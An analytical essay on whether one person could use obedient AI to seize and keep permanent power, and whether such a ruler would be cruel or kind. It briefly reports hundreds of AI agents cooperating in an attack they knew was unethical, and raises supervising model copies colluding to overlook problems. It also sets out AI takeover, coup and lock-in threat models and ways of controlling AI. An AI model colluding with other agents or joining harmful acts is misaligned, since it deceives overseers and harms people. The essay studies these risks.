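This arguably compares AI with a perfect servant, which no past ruler had. Human officials' ambitions, friendships and grudges affect how they carry out orders. If each of the six layers were human and preserved a restriction 90 percent of the time, about 53 percent of the people at the bottom would receive it, compared with 94 percent of the AI agents. These figures are invented, but AI wouldn't have to be flawless to do much better than Larionov's district secretaries.

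A ruler could also train a system on thousands of his past decisions and test it on others it hadn't seen. He can't do that with a minister, or make a million copies of the minister who understands him best. Forethought thinks coup leaders could have AI systems pursue their goals far into the future. If the systems had learned a ruler's wishes well enough, delegating to them would extend his influence instead of diluting it, because they would decide small matters roughly as he would.

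This seems plausible for a ruler with settled views and well-tested systems. But copies of one model also share its mistakes. If 1,000 officials each have an independent 10 percent chance of misreading an order, about 100 will misread it, and the others may notice. If 1,000 copies of one model all read the order the same way, with the same chance of error, there is a 10 percent chance that every copy gets it wrong. Such an error might be easy to correct if the order concerned school timetables, but it would be much harder to correct if the order was to open fire.

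The ruler's past decisions would also be a poor guide to questions he had never considered. Someone who has spent his life on budgets and borders may have no opinion about who should own land on Mars. An AI system that tried its best to give his answer would have to guess, and its guess would depend partly on how its developers had trained it.

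## Would rival powers and death still limit a sole controller?

A ruler whose machines carried out his wishes perfectly would still have to contend with other governments, and he would eventually die. The leaders Jones and Olken studied all faced both limits, so their estimates measure one person's effect on one country over a few years. Someone who ruled every country, or who never left office, could have far more influence without governing any better or worse.

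### One country among many

When many people rule, their good and bad effects partly cancel out. Imagine 200 countries of equal size with unrelated leaders, where one standard deviation of leader quality is worth 1.5 points of annual growth. The standard deviation of the leaders' combined effect on world growth is then only

$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{200}}\approx 0.11$$

percentage points. If one person ruled all 200 countries and affected each of them as much as its own leader does now, it would be the full 1.5 points, about fourteen times as large. Real countries differ greatly in size, so less cancels out in practice.

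Foreigners can also defeat a ruler's plans at home. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years because Germany lost the Second World War. Japan's government almost completely suppressed guns while the country was isolated, but it began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853 to demand trade. Trade also gives outsiders leverage over any ruler who needs what they sell.

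In East Germany, the threat came from emigration and the example of life abroad. Roughly 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, mostly for West Germany, where people spoke the same language and lived better. The government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Two months later the Wall opened. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that the sight of richer and happier societies abroad also made Soviet party members lose faith in their own system.

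AI could weaken some of these limits long before anyone ruled the world. A ruler who didn't need human workers would lose little when they emigrated, and obedient machines would keep obeying him even if life was better in neighboring countries. But foreign armies could still invade, and foreign suppliers could withhold chips. He would need a very large lead in AI to be safe from both.

### Could one project leave its rivals behind?

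Some people expect that the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, which would put the leader further ahead. The leader would then use its AI to develop new weapons and defences, and disarm its rivals with little loss to itself.

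The main reason to expect faster progress is that the supply of AI labour is growing so quickly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, but the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total humans can do. Once AI can do about as much as humans, research should speed up enormously.

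A short lead could become a large one if better AI is better at improving AI. If two projects are six months apart and their abilities double every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the gap widens. If the leader's next doubling takes 12 months, the following three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so after 22.5 months the leader is 16 times as capable as when it started. The follower, on the same path six months later, hasn't yet reached four times the leader's starting level.

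Doublings could also take longer and longer if easy improvements run out or research depends on experiments that need more chips. Rivals could act in the meantime. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote as a supporter of the doctrine, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, but worries that a losing country might attempt military sabotage as a last resort.

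Disarming a nuclear power is probably the hardest part. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Someone would have to build those factories first, and even a few missiles getting through would make the attack a catastrophe for the attacker. The doctrine also depends on the leader being able to control its own AI.

Someone could end up in control without having won the AI race. Forethought points out that if AI gave one country extreme dominance, the leaders of a successful coup there could effectively seize control of the rest of the world.

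### Rivals a few months behind

So far, no developer has got far ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one measure of ability. By that measure, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months.

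A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so anyone who wanted to be the only person with advanced AI would have to stop others from using their copies. Taking away the chips needed to run them might be easier than deleting every copy, because chip ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

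A chief executive of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic who tried to seize power would face a serious obstacle, because both companies rent almost all their computing power and the owners could switch off the computers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

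Countries are further apart than companies. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's main chip is about one-seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power. They think Huawei will still be around four years behind in 2030, largely because the United States restricts sales of the machines that make the densest chips.

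Data centres show a similar gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest data centres. They put it at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip from 2022, though the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

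Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that puts the amount at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, as much as a dozen Horingers. But foreign governments could cut off that supply.

Models anyone can download are only months behind the leading models, even though chips are very unevenly spread. The top open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai. American companies have far more chips, but this hasn't yet given them an equally large lead in model quality, perhaps because followers can learn from what leaders have already done. Chips could matter more once the contest is about who can run the most agents or do the most AI research with AI. These comparisons also exclude any model that a company keeps to itself.

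The evidence against any one company having sole control soon is therefore fairly strong. The evidence against one country becoming dominant is weaker, because the five largest chip owners are all American.

### What a government can do to an AI company

On 25 September 2026 a US appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

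The appeals court majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to reconsider.

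The government didn't take over Anthropic or its models, so the case shows only part of what a state could do. But governments can punish companies over how they control their products, which is an obstacle for any chief executive who hopes to rule through AI. The case may help a president with the same ambition, because the restrictions Anthropic wanted would have limited what a head of state could do with its AI, and the appeals court treated the company's influence over its models as part of the danger. The California ruling suggests that courts might restrain such a president if he obeyed them.

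### Could a controller avoid the delays?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they considered transformative but "normal".

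Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended AI research, as opposed to tasks where success is easy to check. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This is evidence against a runaway lead now, but weaker evidence against one with later models. They plan to repeat the test regularly.

A sole controller might avoid many of the delays by going around existing organisations. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, with two years spent on discovery, four on approvals and negotiations, and four on observing its effects in people. Instant discovery would cut the total to eight years. A controller who could also overrule regulators and open hospitals staffed by machines could cut it to four. To go faster still, he would have to predict the results without trials or accept that the drug might seriously harm some patients.

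So delays caused by people who can object would shrink a lot, while those caused by biology or construction would shrink less. But Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI could replace organisations so completely. They argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a controller would have to keep some human officials and put up with their delays.

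The controller would also still think at human speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century happened ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. A president facing rivals might have to decide at that speed or let AI decide for him. A sole controller could slow everything down, because nobody could take advantage of the delay.

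### If the ruler did not die

Ageing seems to have shortened most dictators' rule only slightly, because most lose power in some other way first. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

Ageing would matter much more to a ruler whom nobody could remove. If a dictator has an 8 percent chance each year of being overthrown and a 2 percent chance of dying, he lasts ten years on average. Removing only the risk of death extends that to 12.5 years, while removing only the risk of overthrow extends it to 50. If AI removed both, his rule would have no expected end. Stalin and Mao were both secure enough to die in office, and Caplan thinks changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

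An autocrat who adds 2.1 points to annual growth makes his country about 23 percent richer in ten years. To illustrate what more time could do, suppose he rules for fifty years, his advantage lasts and everything else stays the same. The country's income relative to what it would have been is then

$$1.021^{50}\approx 2.8$$

After a thousand years it would be about a billion times as much, so this calculation should not be read as a forecast. Jones and Olken compared five-year periods, and nobody has measured whether a good ruler still adds 2.1 points in his fifth decade. Some of the best things a ruler can do, such as ending a disastrous farm policy, can only be done once. If his advantage halved every ten years, he would make the country at most about 35 percent richer, however long he ruled.

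### Keeping a ruler's goals after he is gone

A ruler might also influence the distant future through machines that went on pursuing his goals. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called his own argument for this kind of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since argued in much more detail that AGI could make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They mostly don't claim that anyone will build such an institution.

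The institution would first need to store the goal. Writing is a poor way to do this, because it doesn't cover situations the writer never imagined. The Bible still influences people, but nobody can ask its writers about gene editing. An AI system that had spent years learning exactly what a ruler wanted could answer such questions, and the institution could store that system as data.

Copying protects the data. If each copy of a piece of data has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of an error is

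$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 3\times 0.001^2$$

or about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. This works only if the errors are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world and replace any that it lost.

Perfect storage wouldn't prevent an AI system's goals from changing as it learned. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about this part of their argument, but they suggest several remedies. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested state, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, explain the problem to each in a different way and let them debate it. If some idea kept changing their minds, it could ban the idea. In the extreme case, it could stop all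 philosophy and technological progress.

OpenAI's agents gave some reason for doubt in 2026, when hundreds of them cooperated in an attack they recognised as unethical. Copies that supervise one another might also agree to overlook something. But an institution without competitors could use slow, expensive methods to make its AI reliable, and wouldn't need AI much more capable than people.

Last, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues make the strong assumption that it already has uncontested military and economic power. It could then assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the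 slowest rate they cite, the annual cost would be about $19 trillion after twenty years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

### How temporary power could become permanent

William MacAskill extends this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks events this century could affect how good or bad the future is for as long as civilisation lasts. He estimates that they will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

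A ruler wouldn't need every tool for permanent rule at the start. He might be secure for ten years, use that time to secure his rule for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure it for forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea works only if the ruler keeps getting safer. If every stage has a 10 percent chance of failing, he has only about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten stages, though those would cover more than 10,000 years. If the chance of failure halves at each stage, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, he has about an 81 percent chance of never failing. The assumption that each stage would be safer than the last is the weakest point in the idea, because it depends on threats nobody has met yet.

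MacAskill also describes how a ruler could do without surveillance. Most future minds might be AI, and their designers could choose what those minds want. If a ruler had everyone designed to support him, there would be no rebels to detect.

Rulers might last indefinitely even without defeating their rivals. If territory became much easier to defend than to attack, several rulers could each keep theirs. They could also make treaties that AI systems in every country enforced. Foreign armies would then no longer limit what each ruler did at home, although none would control the world.

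### Changes of mind and outside shocks

A ruler who stays in power for centuries might still change his policies. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might reconsider his values or give up power, but thinks careful reconsideration would be less likely because nobody could make the dictator defend his views or listen to anyone who disagreed. With advanced enough technology, the dictator might alter his own mind so that he could never doubt his religion or party.

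But he would have to want that, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. They also suggest that most people might end up with fairly similar ideas of what is good after thinking for long enough. An institution could be immune to everything except one person's decisions, but then its future would be only as predictable as that person.

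Natural disasters are a smaller threat to such an institution than they might seem. One estimate puts the chance of a natural catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. Machines could survive many disasters that people couldn't, since they don't need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

Finnveden and colleagues are more worried about hacking. Keeping copies of a system in a thousand places protects it from fires and earthquakes, but an attack on a flaw that all the copies share could bring down the whole institution at once. If separate governments ran different systems, the attack might bring down only one government.

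## Does the conduct of past rulers predict what a secure controller would do?

A controller whom no rival, rebel or illness could remove would have more influence than any past ruler, but the extent of his influence doesn't show whether he would use it to end hunger or to torment people. Past rulers acted under pressures that he wouldn't face, so their conduct is only indirect evidence of what he would want.

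### Cruelty with several causes

After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had conspirators hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. Althaus and Baumann cite his minister Albert Speer's recollection that Hitler loved the film and had it shown again and again. Fear of more plots could explain the executions, but if Speer was right, it can't explain the repeated viewings.

Most historical cruelty is harder to classify by motive. Leopold II's agents in the Congo wanted rubber, Stalin wanted to remove anyone who might replace him, and Mao's Great Leap Forward combined ideology with very poor information. A secure and wealthy controller would have less reason to act from fear or greed. But he would also be free of everything that used to restrain his other motives, so his conduct could be better or worse than that of these rulers.

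The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800 and names fanatical ideology as a major cause of eight. It attributes the other two mainly to greed (Leopold's Congo) and competition between states (the First World War). Wealth and safety would weaken both of those motives, but would do much less to change the mind of someone who believed that a whole class or race deserved to die.

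### The case that secure power improves people

Seth Herd makes the most hopeful argument in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. He points out that no past ruler was truly secure. Many monarchs risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost power, and Herd thinks they were ordinary people made worse by the struggle to keep it. He thinks a controller with a loyal superintelligent AI would have nothing to fear and would get honest advice, since the AI would flatter him only if he asked, and he would remember asking. Herd argues that most people would become better over decades or centuries of hearing criticism in complete safety.

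Herd's main historical example is late Russian serfdom. He says that nobles exploited their serfs mostly for money, and that some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. He admits he knows about the period only from asking AI models, so the example illustrates his argument more than it supports it.

The argument holds even if rulers are not generous. Suppose a hospital is worth $100 million to the public, and a ruler values a dollar of other people's benefit at a thousandth of a dollar of his own. The hospital is worth $100,000 to him, so he won't build it if it costs him $10 million, but he will if machines can build it for $1,000. Once helping people is cheap enough, his choice depends only on whether he wishes them well or ill. If he valued their benefit at minus a thousandth of a dollar, he would pay up to $100,000 to stop anyone from building the hospital.

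Helping is cheap only if the ruler has no better use for the machines. Readers argued about this in the replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson, and one suggested that people always want more but get less and less out of each addition. Suppose a ruler keeps a share $x$ of all resources, gives away the rest, and puts a small weight $w$ on everyone else's welfare. If he maximizes

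$$\ln x + w\ln(1-x)$$

he gives away $w/(1+w)$ of everything. With a weight of a thousandth, that is about 0.1 percent. In an economy a million times the size of today's, it would be a thousand times what the whole world now produces. But if he wanted as many statues of himself as possible, and the billionth pleased him as much as the first, he might give away nothing.

Herd estimates a 1 to 10 percent chance that the people most likely to gain control of advanced AI would produce a truly horrible outcome, and expects good or very good results otherwise. This estimate is his personal judgement. He says he is very uncertain and couldn't find better evidence in either direction. He would prefer to slow AI development, and doesn't think anyone should aim for such a ruler if there is a safer option. He defends concentrated power mainly as less dangerous than giving everyone AI that can invent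 new weapons.

Herd also argues that mismanaged famines have killed at least ten times as many people as malice, depending on how one counts deaths that a ruler didn't want but was willing to accept. How one counts them matters a great deal because honest advice helps only a ruler who would act on it. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticizing the Great Leap Forward. Mao had the letter circulated, dismissed Peng and renewed the campaign, and the famine got worse. Herd could reply that Mao took the letter as a challenge to his position, and that advice from a loyal machine wouldn't be one. That may be true, but Mao still put his position ahead of finding out whether Peng was right.

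### Would safety and abundance be enough?

Herd wrote his essay after a debate with another LessWrong writer, cousin_it. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them, and cites how differently Leopold treated Belgians and Congolese. That contrast can't settle the dispute, because Leopold also stood to gain more from abusing the Congolese. A better example is the United States' treatment of Native Americans, whose labour it didn't need but whose land it wanted.

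A controller might be rich enough to leave everyone their land, but cousin_it doubts that he would favour existing people, with all their faults, when he could create others he liked better. One reader who replied to Davidson similarly thinks Hitler was considerate towards his inner circle because he needed them, and might have replaced even them if he could. Another answered that most human desires involve other people, so almost any ruler would want to keep humans around. That desire would offer some protection against extinction but very little against cruelty, because a ruler may want people around so that they can fear him.

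Another of Herd's critics argues that people who torture others for a small profit have shown what they are like, since a decent person would refuse the profit. Herd replies that profit would no longer matter to someone whose machines could make anything. The two are partly talking about different things. A noble who ruined his serfs for a little money clearly cared very little about them, but this doesn't show whether he would wish them well or ill if money were no longer involved.

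Physical safety might not make a ruler feel secure, either. A commenter on the debate notes that many people are already safe and still worry about what others think of them. Herd accepts this, but considers that worry far milder than the fear that one's family will be tortured, and thinks the easiest way to be admired is to make people's lives better. That makes sense for a ruler who wants sincere admiration, but Hitler, Stalin and Mao all built enormous personality cults, which suggests that some rulers will settle for displays of admiration.

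Comfort may also stop people from growing. Another commenter asks Herd to imagine a three-year-old whose AI grants every wish and who faces a challenge only when he asks for one. The child probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult, and a grown man with unlimited power might not improve much either. Herd answers that the ruler doesn't have to improve, because most people already feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. This is easier to defend than the claim that secure power makes people better, but it makes the result depend more on who gets the power.

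A person can have goodwill in general and still feel extreme hatred of particular people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. Some respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist we should create it, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1 percent of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved this. Those who gave all three answers made up 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

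Herd doubts that anyone can hold a grudge for centuries. But according to the essay on fanaticism, fanatics resist reconsidering their beliefs and might still hold them after careful reflection. Answering a survey is easy, though, and most of these people would probably recoil from carrying out such a punishment themselves. A controller with obedient machines would only have to order it.

### Who seeks power and who wins it

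In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that it would be worse for a person to seize control of the world than for an AI system to do so, though this depends heavily on how well developers can train AI to have good values. He thinks that someone willing to seize the world is more likely than most people to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful. He also argues, in Herd's favour, that people often behave badly to get something, so a ruler might treat others better once he had secured his power.

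Althaus and Baumann give two reasons why people with malevolent traits often reach the top. Narcissists and Machiavellians tend to crave power and fame, so more of them try. Where murder and betrayal decide who rules, people reluctant to commit either will usually lose.

Herd thinks this is incomplete, because people often gain power by seeming trustworthy. He also suggests that decent people might take control if their AI told them that everyone could otherwise die. In that case, willingness to seize power would be weaker evidence of someone's character, although a ruthless person could give the same excuse.

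The prevalence of these traits gives some idea of how strong the selection might be. *What is malevolence?*, a review of research on dark personality traits, reports a meta-analysis of 16 samples that put psychopathy at 4.5 percent of adults. Among managers, executives and some other professionals, it was 12.9 percent, which makes the odds that a given person is a psychopath roughly three times as high. Suppose that 1 percent of people are dangerously sadistic, and that each stage on the way to sole control likewise triples the odds that a person is.

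| Stages of selection | Chance that the winner is dangerously sadistic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |

One or two such stages give a chance within Herd's range, and three give a chance well above it. The calculation is only an illustration, because psychopathy differs from sadism and a strict clinical checklist finds psychopathy in only 1.2 percent of adults. The real effect of selection could be much weaker, or it could be stronger in a violent struggle for power.

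Candidates for German state parliaments also scored higher than German students on a general measure of dark traits, by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But the psychologist Craig Neumann says in PsyPost's *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* that people with malevolent traits "do not get ahead" despite their cheating. Both could be true, since psychopathy is linked to prison and homelessness as well as to management. These traits may ruin most people who have them but help the few with enough self-control to hide them.

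Research on strongmen suggests the same. In *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared 157 leaders who had stood in 81 elections, using ratings by more than 1,800 scholars. They classed 14 as having autocratic tendencies, among them Vladimir Putin and Viktor Orbán. The scholars rated these 14 as less agreeable and less emotionally stable than the others, and higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The 14 were not all alike. Putin, for example, scored relatively high on strategic planning, according to a summary by the University of Amsterdam's communication research school, ASCoR (2020).

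However, the scholars already knew what these leaders had done. Someone who sees a president jail journalists may well conclude that he is callous, and his callousness then seems to explain the jailings. The study also can't show how these leaders would behave if nobody could remove them.

Voters and colleagues can't reliably spot such people in advance. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill as saying that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he, Churchill, was not wrong about Stalin.

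### Experiments with small amounts of power

Past rulers didn't get their power at random, but psychologists can assign power that way in experiments. Althaus and Baumann cite a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, who had volunteers act as leaders in a game for real money. The leaders decided how much they and their followers received, and could take more for themselves at a cost to the group. Those with more followers, or with more ways to enrich themselves, took more. Honest people behaved better at first, but power still affected them as the game went on.

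These leaders were secure, since their followers couldn't overrule them, and they still behaved worse as their power grew. That counts against the idea that security alone improves people. But they had a reason to be selfish in the game, because they wanted the money. A controller who could have anything he wanted might behave differently.

Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues found in 2018 that people with more power over others tended to be more aggressive and exploitative, while people with more control over their own lives tended to be less so. A sole controller would have as much of both as anyone could, so the study doesn't show which tendency would be stronger.

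Some well-known results about power have not been replicated. In 2010 Dana Carney and colleagues reported that 42 people who briefly held either expansive or cramped poses differed afterwards in their hormones and their willingness to take risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015, the expansive poses made people feel more powerful but didn't change their hormones or risk-taking. Bendahan's experiments are more convincing, because they involved about 700 people and measured what leaders did with real money. But an experiment that lasts an afternoon, however reliable, is weak evidence about how someone would behave after a century of absolute power.

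### Augustus and Stalin after their rivals were gone

If Herd is right, rulers should become less brutal once they have defeated their rivals. The Roman emperor Augustus is one of the best examples of this. In 43 BC, when he was about 20 and fighting for power, he and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. The ancient historian Appian says they condemned about 300 senators and 2,000 other wealthy Romans. After Augustus defeated his last major rival in 31 BC, he ruled for more than forty years without doing anything similar. The philosopher Seneca later contrasted his mild old age with his violent youth.

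Augustus was still not secure in Herd's sense. He needed senators to help him govern and soldiers to keep him in power, and senators had murdered his adoptive father, Julius Caesar. He may have been mild to avoid the same fate. If so, a secure ruler might not have been so mild.

Stalin's record is harder to interpret. Soviet police files record 1,118 executions in political cases in 1936, 353,074 in 1937, 328,618 in 1938 and 2,552 in 1939. The purges of those years made him secure against his own allies, and executions then fell by more than 99 percent. But he had defeated his main rivals before the mass executions began. The figures also leave out the roughly 22,000 Polish prisoners whom he and his colleagues ordered shot in 1940. In 1944 he deported about half a million Chechens and Ingush. Early in 1953, when he was 74 and had won a world war, the police were still arresting doctors on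 invented charges of plotting to murder Soviet leaders.

Stalin apparently never felt safe, even when his position was about as strong as a dictator's can be. If years of struggle had made him permanently suspicious, protection by loyal machines might have come too late to change him. Someone who had schemed for years to control advanced AI could stay suspicious for the same reason. Herd expects that the first years of such a person's rule might be rough, but thinks centuries of safety would do more to ease the suspicion than the decades Stalin had.

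Two rulers chosen for their fame can't show what usually happens. Jones and Olken found no sign in their larger sample that power corrupts rulers over time, but they measured economic growth, not cruelty.

### Why the average and the worst case can point different ways

Even if Herd is right about most people, the expected result could still be terrible. Suppose a decent controller would make the world better by 1 unit and a sadistic one would make it worse by 100. If the chance of a sadist is $p$, the expected result is

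$$(1-p)\times 1 - p\times 100$$

The expected value is about zero at Herd's lowest figure, 1 percent, and −9.1 at his highest, 10 percent. At 5 percent it is −4.05, even though the outcome would be good 95 times in 100. Two people could therefore accept the same probabilities and reach opposite conclusions if one asks what will probably happen and the other asks about the expected harm.

The figure of 100 is invented, and people disagree about how to weigh extreme suffering against great happiness. If the worst outcome were only as bad as the good one is good, the expected result would be positive anywhere in Herd's range. The worse the bad outcome is relative to the good one, the smaller the chance of a sadist needed to bring the expected result down to zero.

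| How many times larger the harm is than the benefit | Chance of a sadist at which the expected result is zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

The harm could well be many times larger than the benefit. A sadistic king needed guards and torturers, and his victims eventually died. A controller with advanced AI might need no human helpers and could keep his victims alive. Past atrocities also varied greatly in size. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, or 68 percent, so judging the danger by a typical episode would miss most of it.

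Nobody could remove a sole controller, and this makes a bad one much more dangerous. Suppose one ruler in a hundred is a sadist, and every ruler serves ten years. Over the long run, people spend 1 percent of their time under sadists. If they can remove a sadist after one year while other rulers still serve ten, the share falls to

$$\frac{0.01\times 1}{0.01\times 1+0.99\times 10}\approx 0.1\%$$

With one permanent controller, there is a 1 percent chance that everyone lives under a sadist for as long as he rules. The expected share of time under a sadist is ten times what it would be if people could remove bad rulers early.

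Herd himself thinks a small group would probably be safer than one person. If three people shared control and any of them could veto an order to torture people, the order would go through only if all three were sadists. If each had a 5 percent chance of being a sadist and their characters were unrelated, the chance of that would be one in 8,000. It would be much higher if one of them had picked the other two.
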